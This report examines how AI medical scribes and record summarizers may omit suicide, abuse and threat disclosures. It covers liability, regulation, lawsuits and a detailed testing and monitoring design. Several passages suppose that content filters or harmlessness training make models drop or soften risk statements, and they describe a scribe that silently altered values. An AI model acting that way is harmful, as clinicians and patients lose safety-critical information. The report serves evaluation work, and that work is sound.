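A doctor would have a stronger case if she signed the note twenty patients later because her employer had left no time for checking. NHS England expects users to check notes "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and a patient's lawyer could use that line as easily against an employer as against a doctor. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, warns doctors against signing on the assumption that the software captured everything important.

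The argument is even weaker for summarizers. A junior doctor who signs a discharge summary drafted from forty notes may never have met the nurse who heard the patient's disclosure. He can't check the draft against his own memory, and rereading all forty notes would remove most of the software's benefit.

A clinician also has little control over the causes of an omission, because they can't inspect the content filter's logs or change how a developer trained the model. A patient could try to sue the supplier, but the supplier holds evidence the patient would need. A new EU product liability directive is making such claims easier. It expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't apply in Great Britain.

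Topaz told Shryock that suppliers' contracts in the United States typically limit their liability and shift responsibility to health care organisations. These clauses determine whether the hospital or the supplier pays, but they don't normally bind a patient who never signed them. NHS England advises organisations to divide liability clearly in their contracts, including for templates they develop themselves. If a practice removed the risk heading from its template and the scribe then omitted the man's disclosure, the practice would share the blame.

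Employers usually choose the product as well. NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted" and warns that an NHS trust or primary care provider may be liable if nobody can establish who else is, or if the supplier's cover is inadequate, because the trust or provider has a duty of care to the patient that it can't delegate. State-backed schemes normally pay the damages for negligent NHS care, so an English GP is unlikely to pay them herself, but her professional regulator could still investigate her.

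In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, the Ontario family doctors Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff write that physicians don't have to use a scribe from the province's approved list, but that they received an assurance that the listed products met provincial requirements for clinical functions. Most of those products had missed mental health details in the province's own tests. The assurance wouldn't excuse a doctor who signed a note she knew was incomplete, but it does make the agency that approved the product partly answerable.

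The signature is good evidence of who had to check the note, but not of who caused the omission or who could most easily have prevented it.

### Claims so far

There appears to be no published malpractice judgment or coroner's report about a risk statement missing from an AI-written note. In September, Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes at all. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told Brady "that doesn't mean there are zero".

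The lack of legal cases over omitted risk statements is weak evidence that the omissions have done no harm. Malpractice claims often take years, and many end in confidential settlements. A family may not know that software drafted the note, and a coroner can't check the note against the recording if it has been deleted.

Patients have sued over privacy instead. A patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego alleges that a clinic recorded his appointment without consent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He found out by reading his notes. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Washington, Gueretta and Matulic (2026) object to a scribe that sent confidential conversations to outside companies for processing. Van Alstin reported in November 2026, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI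 model*, that a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges the supplier used recordings to improve its products. These cases could still affect risk statements indirectly, by giving hospitals another reason to delete recordings early.

### What regulators require

British regulators have recently loosened their position. When NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025, Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* explained that a scribe counted as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. That October, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) required suppliers to hold Class I device status, the lowest-risk class, for which manufacturers largely certify themselves. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found that nine of the 118 scribes on offer to British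 clinicians in November 2025 explicitly claimed Class I status.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, changed the regulatory position on 29 July 2026 with *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe that only summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Software that drafts a discharge summary from the record is not a device either, provided a clinician reviews the summary and the software adds no recommendations of its own. A product that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is an ordinary scribe whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if the software is the same as a non-device scribe's.

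Makers of medical devices must by law report serious incidents to the MHRA, including deaths their devices may have contributed to. If a scribe falls outside the device rules, its maker has no such duty, even when the scribe leaves out an important sentence. NHS England still requires suppliers of all digital health products to meet a clinical safety standard, and NHS organisations can report incidents through their own systems.

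The rules could also discourage suppliers from building a useful safeguard, a note that the clinician didn't ask about suicide. NHS England wants suppliers to minimise the risk of users asking a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't a registered medical device. A line such as "suicidal thoughts: not asked", which the psychiatrists in Dubai valued, might seem to fall under that warning. The MHRA is more relaxed, and its examples of products that aren't medical devices include one that presents "reminders or checks for potentially missing data". Suppliers would benefit from a clear statement that a scribe may point out when the clinician hasn't asked about suicide.

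The October version of NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers, up from 19, and leaves all assurance to local organisations. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when a supplier updates its AI model. A hospital could use those rights to demand notice of changes to a content filter, which might otherwise happen unannounced.

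In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does not review most scribes because they count as administrative tools. Topaz, in his interview with Shryock, calls this a loophole and wants suppliers to report error rates before they sell a product. He is especially concerned about psychiatry because so much there depends on nuance.

Australian guidance relies heavily on the individual doctor. The national regulator of health practitioners and the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) both stress that practitioners remain responsible for safe care, according to Insight's *Medical bodies urge caution in new guidance on use of AI scribes*. The college tells doctors to check drafts for "false positives and negatives" and add whatever is missing, as Rheumatology Republic's *Your notes, your responsibility* reports. RACGP's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes* also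 advises practices to get legal advice on contracts. Similarly, *In focus topics*, from the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists, makes psychiatrists responsible for ensuring that their use of AI, including any saved transcripts, breaches no legal obligation.

Hardly any of this guidance mentions suicide or safeguarding explicitly. NHS England lists "missing critical information" as a hazard and refers to "highly sensitive conversations", but its guidance on scribes names neither subject. None of the MHRA's nine example products involves either. The clearest exception is the College of Family Physicians of Canada's warning about suicide risk assessments.

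More specific advice may be coming in England. In May 2026, the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *RCPsych and NHS England to develop guidance on use of Ambient Voice* (2026) promised joint guidance by September on using scribes with patients who have mental health needs, learning disabilities or neurodivergent conditions. The guidance is meant for GP surgeries and general hospitals as well as psychiatric services, and will cover consent, accountability, risk management and when a scribe is unsuitable. As of early December, there was no sign of a published version.

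## How to test a scribe or summarizer for understated risk

The missing study would count which facts AI-written notes keep when researchers know exactly what the patient said. Actors would perform the same consultation twice, changing one fact. In one version, the man with back pain mentions his thoughts about the tablets, and in the other he mentions coughing up blood. If a scribe leaves out the thoughts about the tablets more often than the coughing up blood across hundreds of such pairs, it handles risk worse than other serious facts.

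Researchers have planted facts to test scribes before. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a scribe built at Duke University on 40 recorded visits and in simulations (*An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Duke proposes evaluation framework for AI scribes as VC dollars pour in*, the scribe put nonsensical values into the note without a warning in 60% of cases and flagged them in 4%. Sometimes it changed a value to a sensible one without telling the user. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with risk statements.

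### Writing the consultations

A first study could start with 100 base consultations that clinicians write around ordinary reasons for a visit. Each has three gaps of about 30 seconds, near the beginning, middle and end. A planted exchange fills one gap, and small talk fills the other two. The exchange includes the clinician's reply, because it would be unrealistic for a doctor to hear about an overdose and not respond. Actors record each base consultation once and the exchanges separately, so the rest of the audio is identical in every version.

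Each base consultation gets three risk exchanges, three matching exchanges about something else, and one version with small talk in all three gaps. That makes 700 recordings and 300 pairs, which the researchers might divide like this:

| Planted risk statement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, 20 at each level of the Columbia scale | 100 |
| Past suicide attempts and self-harm | 40 |
| Abuse and neglect | 60 |
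| Threats to others | 40 |
| Denials of any of these | 60 |

The comparison fact has to match the risk statement in length, position, speaker and directness. Otherwise a scribe that handles hints badly would appear to handle suicide badly. These invented lines show the idea:

| | Plain wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | "Some nights I think about taking all my tablets at once. I wouldn't, though." | "Some nights I look at all those tablets and think, well, that'd be one way to get some sleep. I wouldn't, though." |
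| Coughing up blood | "Some mornings I cough up a bit of blood. It's never very much, though." | "Some mornings I have a good cough and the tissue isn't exactly white afterwards. It's never much, though." |

A test would also benefit from comparison facts that people find embarrassing, such as incontinence. If a scribe omits those as often as it omits suicidal thoughts, the cause is more likely to be how people talk about awkward subjects than the subject of suicide itself.

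Clinical importance is the hardest thing to match. A panel of clinicians who don't know the study's purpose should use written rules to rate every planted fact by how much it would change what the next clinician does. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of clinical details without a rubric, the models' agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66. The two figures come from different pairs of models and different sets of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

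The scripts should also vary in who mentions the risk (the patient, a relative or an interpreter), where in the conversation it comes up, the accent or language, and the type of visit. Two wordings, three speakers, three positions, six accents or languages and five visit types give 540 combinations for every planted statement. Testers don't need to record them all, because standard experiment-design software can choose a balanced subset in which, for example, each accent appears about equally often with early and late disclosures.

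Several casts with different accents should perform the same 20 scripts, because the effect of an accent is easy to confuse with the difficulty of the case. The comparison by Reddy and colleagues, which NEJM Clinician summarises, used only five simulated visits. Speakers had accents in two of them, one recording was noisy, and both speakers wore masks in one. With so few cases, a low score could come from the accent or from the case. For tests in other languages, native speakers should write new lines, since a literal translation of "I can't go on" may not be how anyone says it. Developers can do some of this testing before a product reaches patients. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* describes a first stage of role-plays and mock conversations in Arabic.

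The test needs recordings with no risk statement to measure how often the software reports risk that no one stated. The 300 comparison recordings and the 100 with only small talk provide 400. Some of these should contain phrases that software could mistake for risk statements, such as "this back is killing me" or "I could murder my boss".

For a summarizer, the researchers would write 100 artificial patient records of about forty notes each and plant the fact in one note of each record. In one version, a nurse might record suicidal thoughts on Tuesday, followed by a denial that doctors copy into the next ten notes. In the matching version, the nurse records blood in the patient's urine, and the doctors copy forward "no urinary symptoms". The planted entries should also vary in age, because models often misdate self-harm.

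### Running the scribes and grading the notes

A test should use the same performance for every product. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) had two scribes record each simulated visit simultaneously at a Veterans Health Administration centre. Playing a recording to each product also keeps the performance the same, and it lets later researchers repeat the test.

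Researchers should run each recording at least five times, because the same software can write different notes from the same words. They should report how often each statement was lost, since a scribe that loses the same fifth of the statements every time has a different fault from one that loses each statement in one run out of five. Repeated runs don't replace new scripts. If 300 recordings produce 1,500 notes, and the correlation between notes from the same recording is 0.5, those notes carry about as much information as 500 independent ones (1,500 ÷ [1 + 4 × 0.5]).

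When a statement is missing from a note, researchers need to know which step lost it. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) proposes first checking transcription errors by language and accent, then whether the software identified the right speaker, and then what the note left out. If the statement is missing from the transcript, it was lost before the language model wrote the note.

Two clinicians grade each note without knowing which product wrote it or what the actors said. They first read only the note, write down any risk they would act on, and rate suicidal thoughts from 0 to 5. They then see the planted statement and decide whether the note kept it, and whether it is somewhere a colleague would look. The order matters because a grader who already knows about the tablets will find them in a phrase that a busy doctor would pass over.

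Graders may agree with whatever they are shown, a possibility that Fox and colleagues couldn't rule out in their census. Researchers should therefore mix in notes they know are complete and notes from which they have removed one fact. They should also include notes written by clinicians from the same recordings, because a scribe's error rate can look much worse without the clinicians' rate for comparison. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared a scribe's notes with physicians' notes from the same visits in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. Fox and colleagues report that raters in that study found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

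General quality scores are a poor substitute for these judgments. Raters usually score clinical notes with the PDQI-9, which covers qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Agreement should be much better on a narrow question such as "Does this note record that he thought about an overdose?" Researchers should report kappa for each type of risk, have a third clinician settle disagreements, and publish the original grades.

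Researchers must also publish the review standard, because a reviewer's instructions can change the error count severalfold. The standard should say how to score borderline cases. For example, a note that says "low mood" does not count as keeping a mention of suicidal thoughts, but one that says "thoughts of overdose" does, even if it omits the number of tablets. Researchers should fix these rules and register their analysis plan before they see any notes. Ekstrom similarly asks health organisations to register their evaluation plans before introducing a scribe.

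If two clinicians each spend three minutes on a note, grading one note from each of the 700 recordings would take about 70 hours in total. A model could check the notes from repeated runs, because each check is for one known fact, and clinicians could review a sample of its answers.

### How many consultations are enough

A scribe that keeps all 300 risk statements could still have a true omission rate of about 1%, because a scribe that loses 1% of statements has a 5% chance of keeping 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the rule of three, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Keeping all 60 statements about abuse would therefore rule out only omission rates above about 5% for those statements.

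The rule is too rough for very small tests, but the exact calculation is easy. A scribe that omitted nothing in Supply Ontario's two test recordings could have had a true omission rate as high as 78%, since at that rate it would still have about a 5% chance of omitting nothing in both (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

Comparing risk statements with other facts takes more data. The next table shows how many unpaired facts are needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

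| Risk statements omitted | Comparison facts omitted | Facts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 |

The ratio is 2.0 in every row, but rare omissions give the researchers less to count. The formula behind the last row is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)²**

Pairing can reduce these numbers. The usual analysis, McNemar's test, ignores pairs in which the scribe kept both facts or lost both, and checks whether the remaining pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If the scribe lost only the risk statement in six pairs and only the comparison fact in none, the exact p-value is 0.03. With five such pairs and none of the other kind, it is 0.06.

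The reduction in sample size depends on how often the scribe loses both facts in a pair. With the same 4% and 2% rates, the study still needs about 1,140 pairs if the losses are unrelated. It needs about 780 if half of the lost comparison facts are in pairs that also lost the risk statement, and about 390 if all of them are. Matched scripts should produce some overlap, because a fact mumbled at the end of a visit is easy to lose whatever it concerns, but the researchers can't know how much until they run a pilot.

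So 300 pairs would be enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, but not from 2% to 4%. If the scribe omitted 12 risk statements and 6 comparison facts, differential omission would be 2.0, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.8 to 5.3. The scribe might omit risk statements no more often than comparison facts, or five times as often, so it would be wrong to report only "no significant difference". The intervals should also account for three pairs sharing each base consultation. Researchers can do this by resampling whole consultations, as Fox and colleagues did in their census.

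Starting with 300 pairs still makes sense, because a study of that size will detect omissions if they are as common as the worst audits suggest. If scribes omit very little, the researchers can justify paying for more pairs.

### Separating the causes

A second experiment would give the 600 paired transcripts directly to language models, without the audio. Researchers would vary whether a content filter is on, how much harmlessness training the model has had, and which headings the template contains.

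To measure a filter's effect, testers can run an open model on their own computers with and without the filter, which doesn't require a supplier's permission. A scribe company with approval to turn off its commercial filter should repeat the test with that filter, because filters differ.

Harmlessness training is harder to vary. Two commercial models also differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them would prove little. A cleaner method is to make two copies of one open model that has not had safety training. Both are trained on the same examples of instruction-following and summarization, and one is also trained on examples of refusal and caution. Using "uncensored" versions of open models would take less work, but removing their caution may also have changed how they summarize.

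The test needs three versions of the note template: one with no place for risk, one with a neutral heading such as "Other matters raised", and one with an explicit heading for suicide, abuse and threats. The neutral heading gives statements about risk a place in the note. The explicit heading also prompts the model to look for them, so it could recover lost statements whatever had caused the loss.

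The percentages below are invented. The first number in each cell is the share of risk statements omitted, and the second is the share of comparison facts omitted.

| If the cause is | Usual setup | Filter off | Less harmlessness training | Neutral heading added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content filter | 12 / 4 | **4 / 4** | 12 / 4 | 12 / 4 |
| Harmlessness training | 12 / 4 | 12 / 4 | **4 / 4** | 12 / 4 |
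| A template with no place for risk | 12 / 4 | 12 / 4 | 12 / 4 | **4 / 4** |
| A limit on length | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 |

The result to look for is a change in the ratio between the two omission rates. If the copy with less harmlessness training omitted 6% of risk statements and 2% of comparison facts, it would be a better summarizer overall, but the ratio would still be 3. That would count against harmlessness training as the reason risk statements are omitted more often. In the last row, only a longer note would reduce omissions, and it should do so for both kinds of fact.

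Real results will probably have more than one cause. A filter might block only the level 5 statements while the template loses the level 1 statements, so the researchers should look at each level separately.

Testers should also measure whether the summary preserves severity, because harmlessness training might lead a model to mention a risk but leave out the details. A fair comparison would be between the number of tablets a patient thinks of taking in an overdose and the number he takes each day for pain. If the model leaves out both numbers, it is just being brief, but if it leaves out only the overdose number, it is treating self-harm differently.

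Two filter settings, two models and three templates make 12 conditions. Five runs of each transcript would bring the total to 36,000 notes. Fox and colleagues paid $0.046 a note for their single-prompt check, and checking every note at that price would cost about $1,660. Training the two copies and having clinicians verify a sample would cost far more.

### What existing frameworks measure

The frameworks hospitals can already use cover much of this method, but they don't treat risk statements as a category. The most detailed is the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, which the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American nonprofit, released in July 2026. It recommends measuring clinically significant errors, omissions and differences in transcription accuracy between groups of speakers. For medical terms, it suggests a local target of at least 90% recall, reported separately for diagnoses,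 medications, procedures, laboratory results, symptoms and allergies. It also calls for hospitals to escalate any missed high-risk medication, allergy, diagnosis or follow-up instruction. Suicidal thoughts might count as a symptom, but a scribe could then meet the target while missing one disclosure in ten.

Disclosures of abuse could get less protection under this scheme. CHAI has a separate measure for "non-clinical but contextually important" information, such as social context and patients' concerns, and a hospital might well count "she's frightened of her husband" under it. The suggested target for that measure is a downward trend in omissions, with manual review of the important ones, so a scribe could meet it while still omitting many disclosures. CHAI says that its benchmarks are reference points and that organisations should set their own thresholds, so a hospital could add a stricter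 one for risk.

Quality scores can also mislead, because high marks on other items can outweigh a dangerous omission. Ha and colleagues rated notes from 1 to 3 on seven items and averaged the ratings. A note that omitted a suicide plan would still average 2.7 if it scored 1 for comprehensiveness and 3 on the other six items.

NHS England tells buyers to ask for evidence on the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions" and to confirm that the product works with different accents. It sets no maximum rate. For its supplier registry, it checks only whether suppliers have completed the requirements.

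Evaluations of scribes in everyday use have mostly measured things other than understated risk. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations from real clinics and found that none systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story, and none reported results by language and demographic group.

### Pass marks before purchase

In July 2026, scribes that only summarize stopped counting as medical devices, so English buyers now have less outside assurance and a hospital's own tests matter more. The Royal College of Physicians has expressed concern about the decision.

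Ontario's tender shows why a test needs a minimum pass mark. The 20 approved suppliers averaged 12 points out of 20 for accuracy, and the rules would have allowed a supplier to be approved with zero. Bidders had to describe how they controlled bias but did not have to submit test results. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended requiring evidence of bias testing or having the buyer run its own tests.

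A buyer could pass any scribe that loses no more than eight of the 300 planted statements. For a scribe that lost exactly eight, the upper 95% confidence limit on the omission rate would be just under 5%. A scribe with a true omission rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would pass less than 5% of the time. Clinicians and patients should decide whether 5% is acceptable, and they may want a stricter limit. A scribe should probably fail, whatever its total, if it loses a specific plan with intent, a threat against a named person or a child's disclosure of abuse. The buyer also needs to limit invented risk, or a supplier could pass by mentioning suicide in every note.

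Suppliers shouldn't see the recordings in advance. The buyer can play them in random order at a live demonstration and collect the notes on the spot. NHS England limits pilots to four months, which is long enough to run the whole test.

The buyer should also have the test team force a filter to block text and check what appears on the clinician's screen. An acceptable message would identify the missing part of the conversation, for example "11:20 to 12:05 could not be processed. Please write this part yourself." The tool should fail the test if it leaves a section blank or produces a fluent note with no warning.

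### Safeguards and monitoring after purchase

The most useful change to the note itself would be a mandatory risk field that the clinician has to confirm before signing. It would offer four entries:

- **Disclosed:** the patient's words, who said them, and a link to that moment in the transcript.
- **Denied:** the clinician's question and the patient's answer, so that a denial about tonight doesn't become a denial about everything.
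- **Not discussed:** no one raised the subject.
- **Unclear:** the software found something that might be a risk statement and couldn't interpret it.

The link to the transcript will stop working when the practice deletes the transcript, so the quotation has to be in the note. If an abusive partner might read an entry, the clinician also needs a way to move it to a restricted part of the record or leave it out.

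In Britain, a field that quotes the patient probably wouldn't turn a scribe into a medical device. The MHRA says software is not a device if it organises information from a consultation into structured data for a clinician to confirm and isn't meant to derive new information that affects a decision. A field that calculated a suicide risk score might not fit that description.

After launch, somebody has to compare live notes with their recordings. NHS England says organisations should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Random sampling would be slow. If 3% of consultations contain a risk statement, reviewers would have to check 10,000 to find about 300. A clinic could instead pick consultations in which the patient gave a positive answer to the suicide question on the PHQ-9, the doctor made a safeguarding referral, or a model found possible risk in the transcript.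 It should also check a smaller random sample, because those methods will miss some indirect disclosures.

This test only works if the recordings still exist. CHAI notes that some suppliers delete audio immediately and others keep it for around 90 days. A clinic could keep a sample of recordings for a month, tell patients it is doing so, and delete the sample after the review.

A health system could watch for changes with less effort by comparing notes from matched groups of patients, as Castro and colleagues did. If mentions of suicidal thoughts fell after an update, the health system would have a reason to check the recordings, though the fall alone wouldn't prove that the scribe was at fault.

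A scribe or summarizer needs a new test after every model update. The simplest method is to run the same recordings through the old and new versions and apply McNemar's test to the differences. Suppliers may not have a good procedure for this. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that researchers at Suki, which sells a scribe, reviewed existing frameworks and found none that combined sentence-level error detection, agreement between raters and a statistical test for deciding whether to release a new model. Suki is developing its own framework, so it has an interest in finding the others inadequate, but the gap does exist for risk statements.

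Clinics also need to know when a product has been updated. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products in their census. Contracts should require one, alongside the monitoring rights that NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure. CHAI goes further and recommends recording the model version and guardrail settings for each consultation. An investigator could then find out which filter was active when a disclosure was omitted.

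Because suppliers can change filters without notice, a clinic should also run about 60 planted recordings every week. If it uses different ones each week, five weeks without a loss would give 300 trials. It should keep the recordings secret and replace some each year, so that suppliers can't tune their products to pass.

### Objections

Few clinics could pay for 700 recordings and 70 hours of clinicians' time for each product, but a national body could produce the recordings once and use them to test every supplier. For the 30 suppliers on NHS England's registry, the first round of grading would take about 2,100 hours, a little more than a full-time clinician works in a year. That would cost little compared with the scribes themselves, but repeating all of it after every update would be too expensive. Routine updates would need a smaller set of recordings, checked mostly by a model.

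Actors reading a script pause, interrupt and mumble less than frightened patients, and the evidence suggests that scripts can be too easy. In the census by Fox and colleagues, 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations, in which real clinicians saw actors playing patients, had a verified error. The rate was 18.3% for scripts written to contain traps and 13.5% for scripts by a writer who didn't know about the traps.

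In Brunner and colleagues' study, specialists gave notes from simulated visits an average of 36.2 out of 50, which is lower than scores from live clinics. The team deliberately chose hard scenarios, with interpreters, relatives and noisy interruptions, and this could explain most of the difference. A test with planted lines is therefore good for comparing products and finding faults, but a poor guide to exactly how often they understate risk in a real clinic. People who have been suicidal or lived with abuse could rewrite the lines to sound less scripted, and monitoring live notes would show how much the test results differ from real use.

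Clinicians ignore warnings that are usually wrong, a problem called alert fatigue. Suppose 3% of consultations contain a risk statement and a check flags 90% of those. Out of 1,000 consultations, it would flag 27 correctly. If it also flagged 2% of the other consultations, it would raise about 19 false alarms, and more than half of its warnings would be right. If it flagged 10% of them, it would raise 97 false alarms, and only about one warning in five would be right. Buyers should therefore set the limit on false alarms before they switch on a check.

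Similarly, if a mandatory field says "not discussed" in 97 of 100 notes, clinicians will learn to confirm it without looking. A clinic could require an active choice only when the transcript contains possible risk, or in visits where clinicians are expected to ask, such as a first appointment for depression. It can test whether clinicians still read the field by measuring how often they correct entries that its live audit finds wrong.

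A test that only counts omissions encourages over-recording, because a scribe that pasted in the whole transcript would omit nothing. CHAI treats a large increase in length as a warning sign because extra text makes important information harder to find. The test should set a word limit and deduct marks when a scribe records a higher level on the Columbia scale than the transcript supports.

The pressure can come from hospitals as well as suppliers. A hospital worried about lawsuits may prefer a note that repeats every dark joke, and patients who see such notes may say less next time. One cardiologist in Brunner and colleagues' study worried that a patient who knew about the recording would leave out having been in prison. The test can't measure this effect because its actors follow a script. But testers can avoid making it worse by counting it as a failure when the tool records a joke as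 a threat, and by never penalising a clinician's deliberate decision to leave something out.
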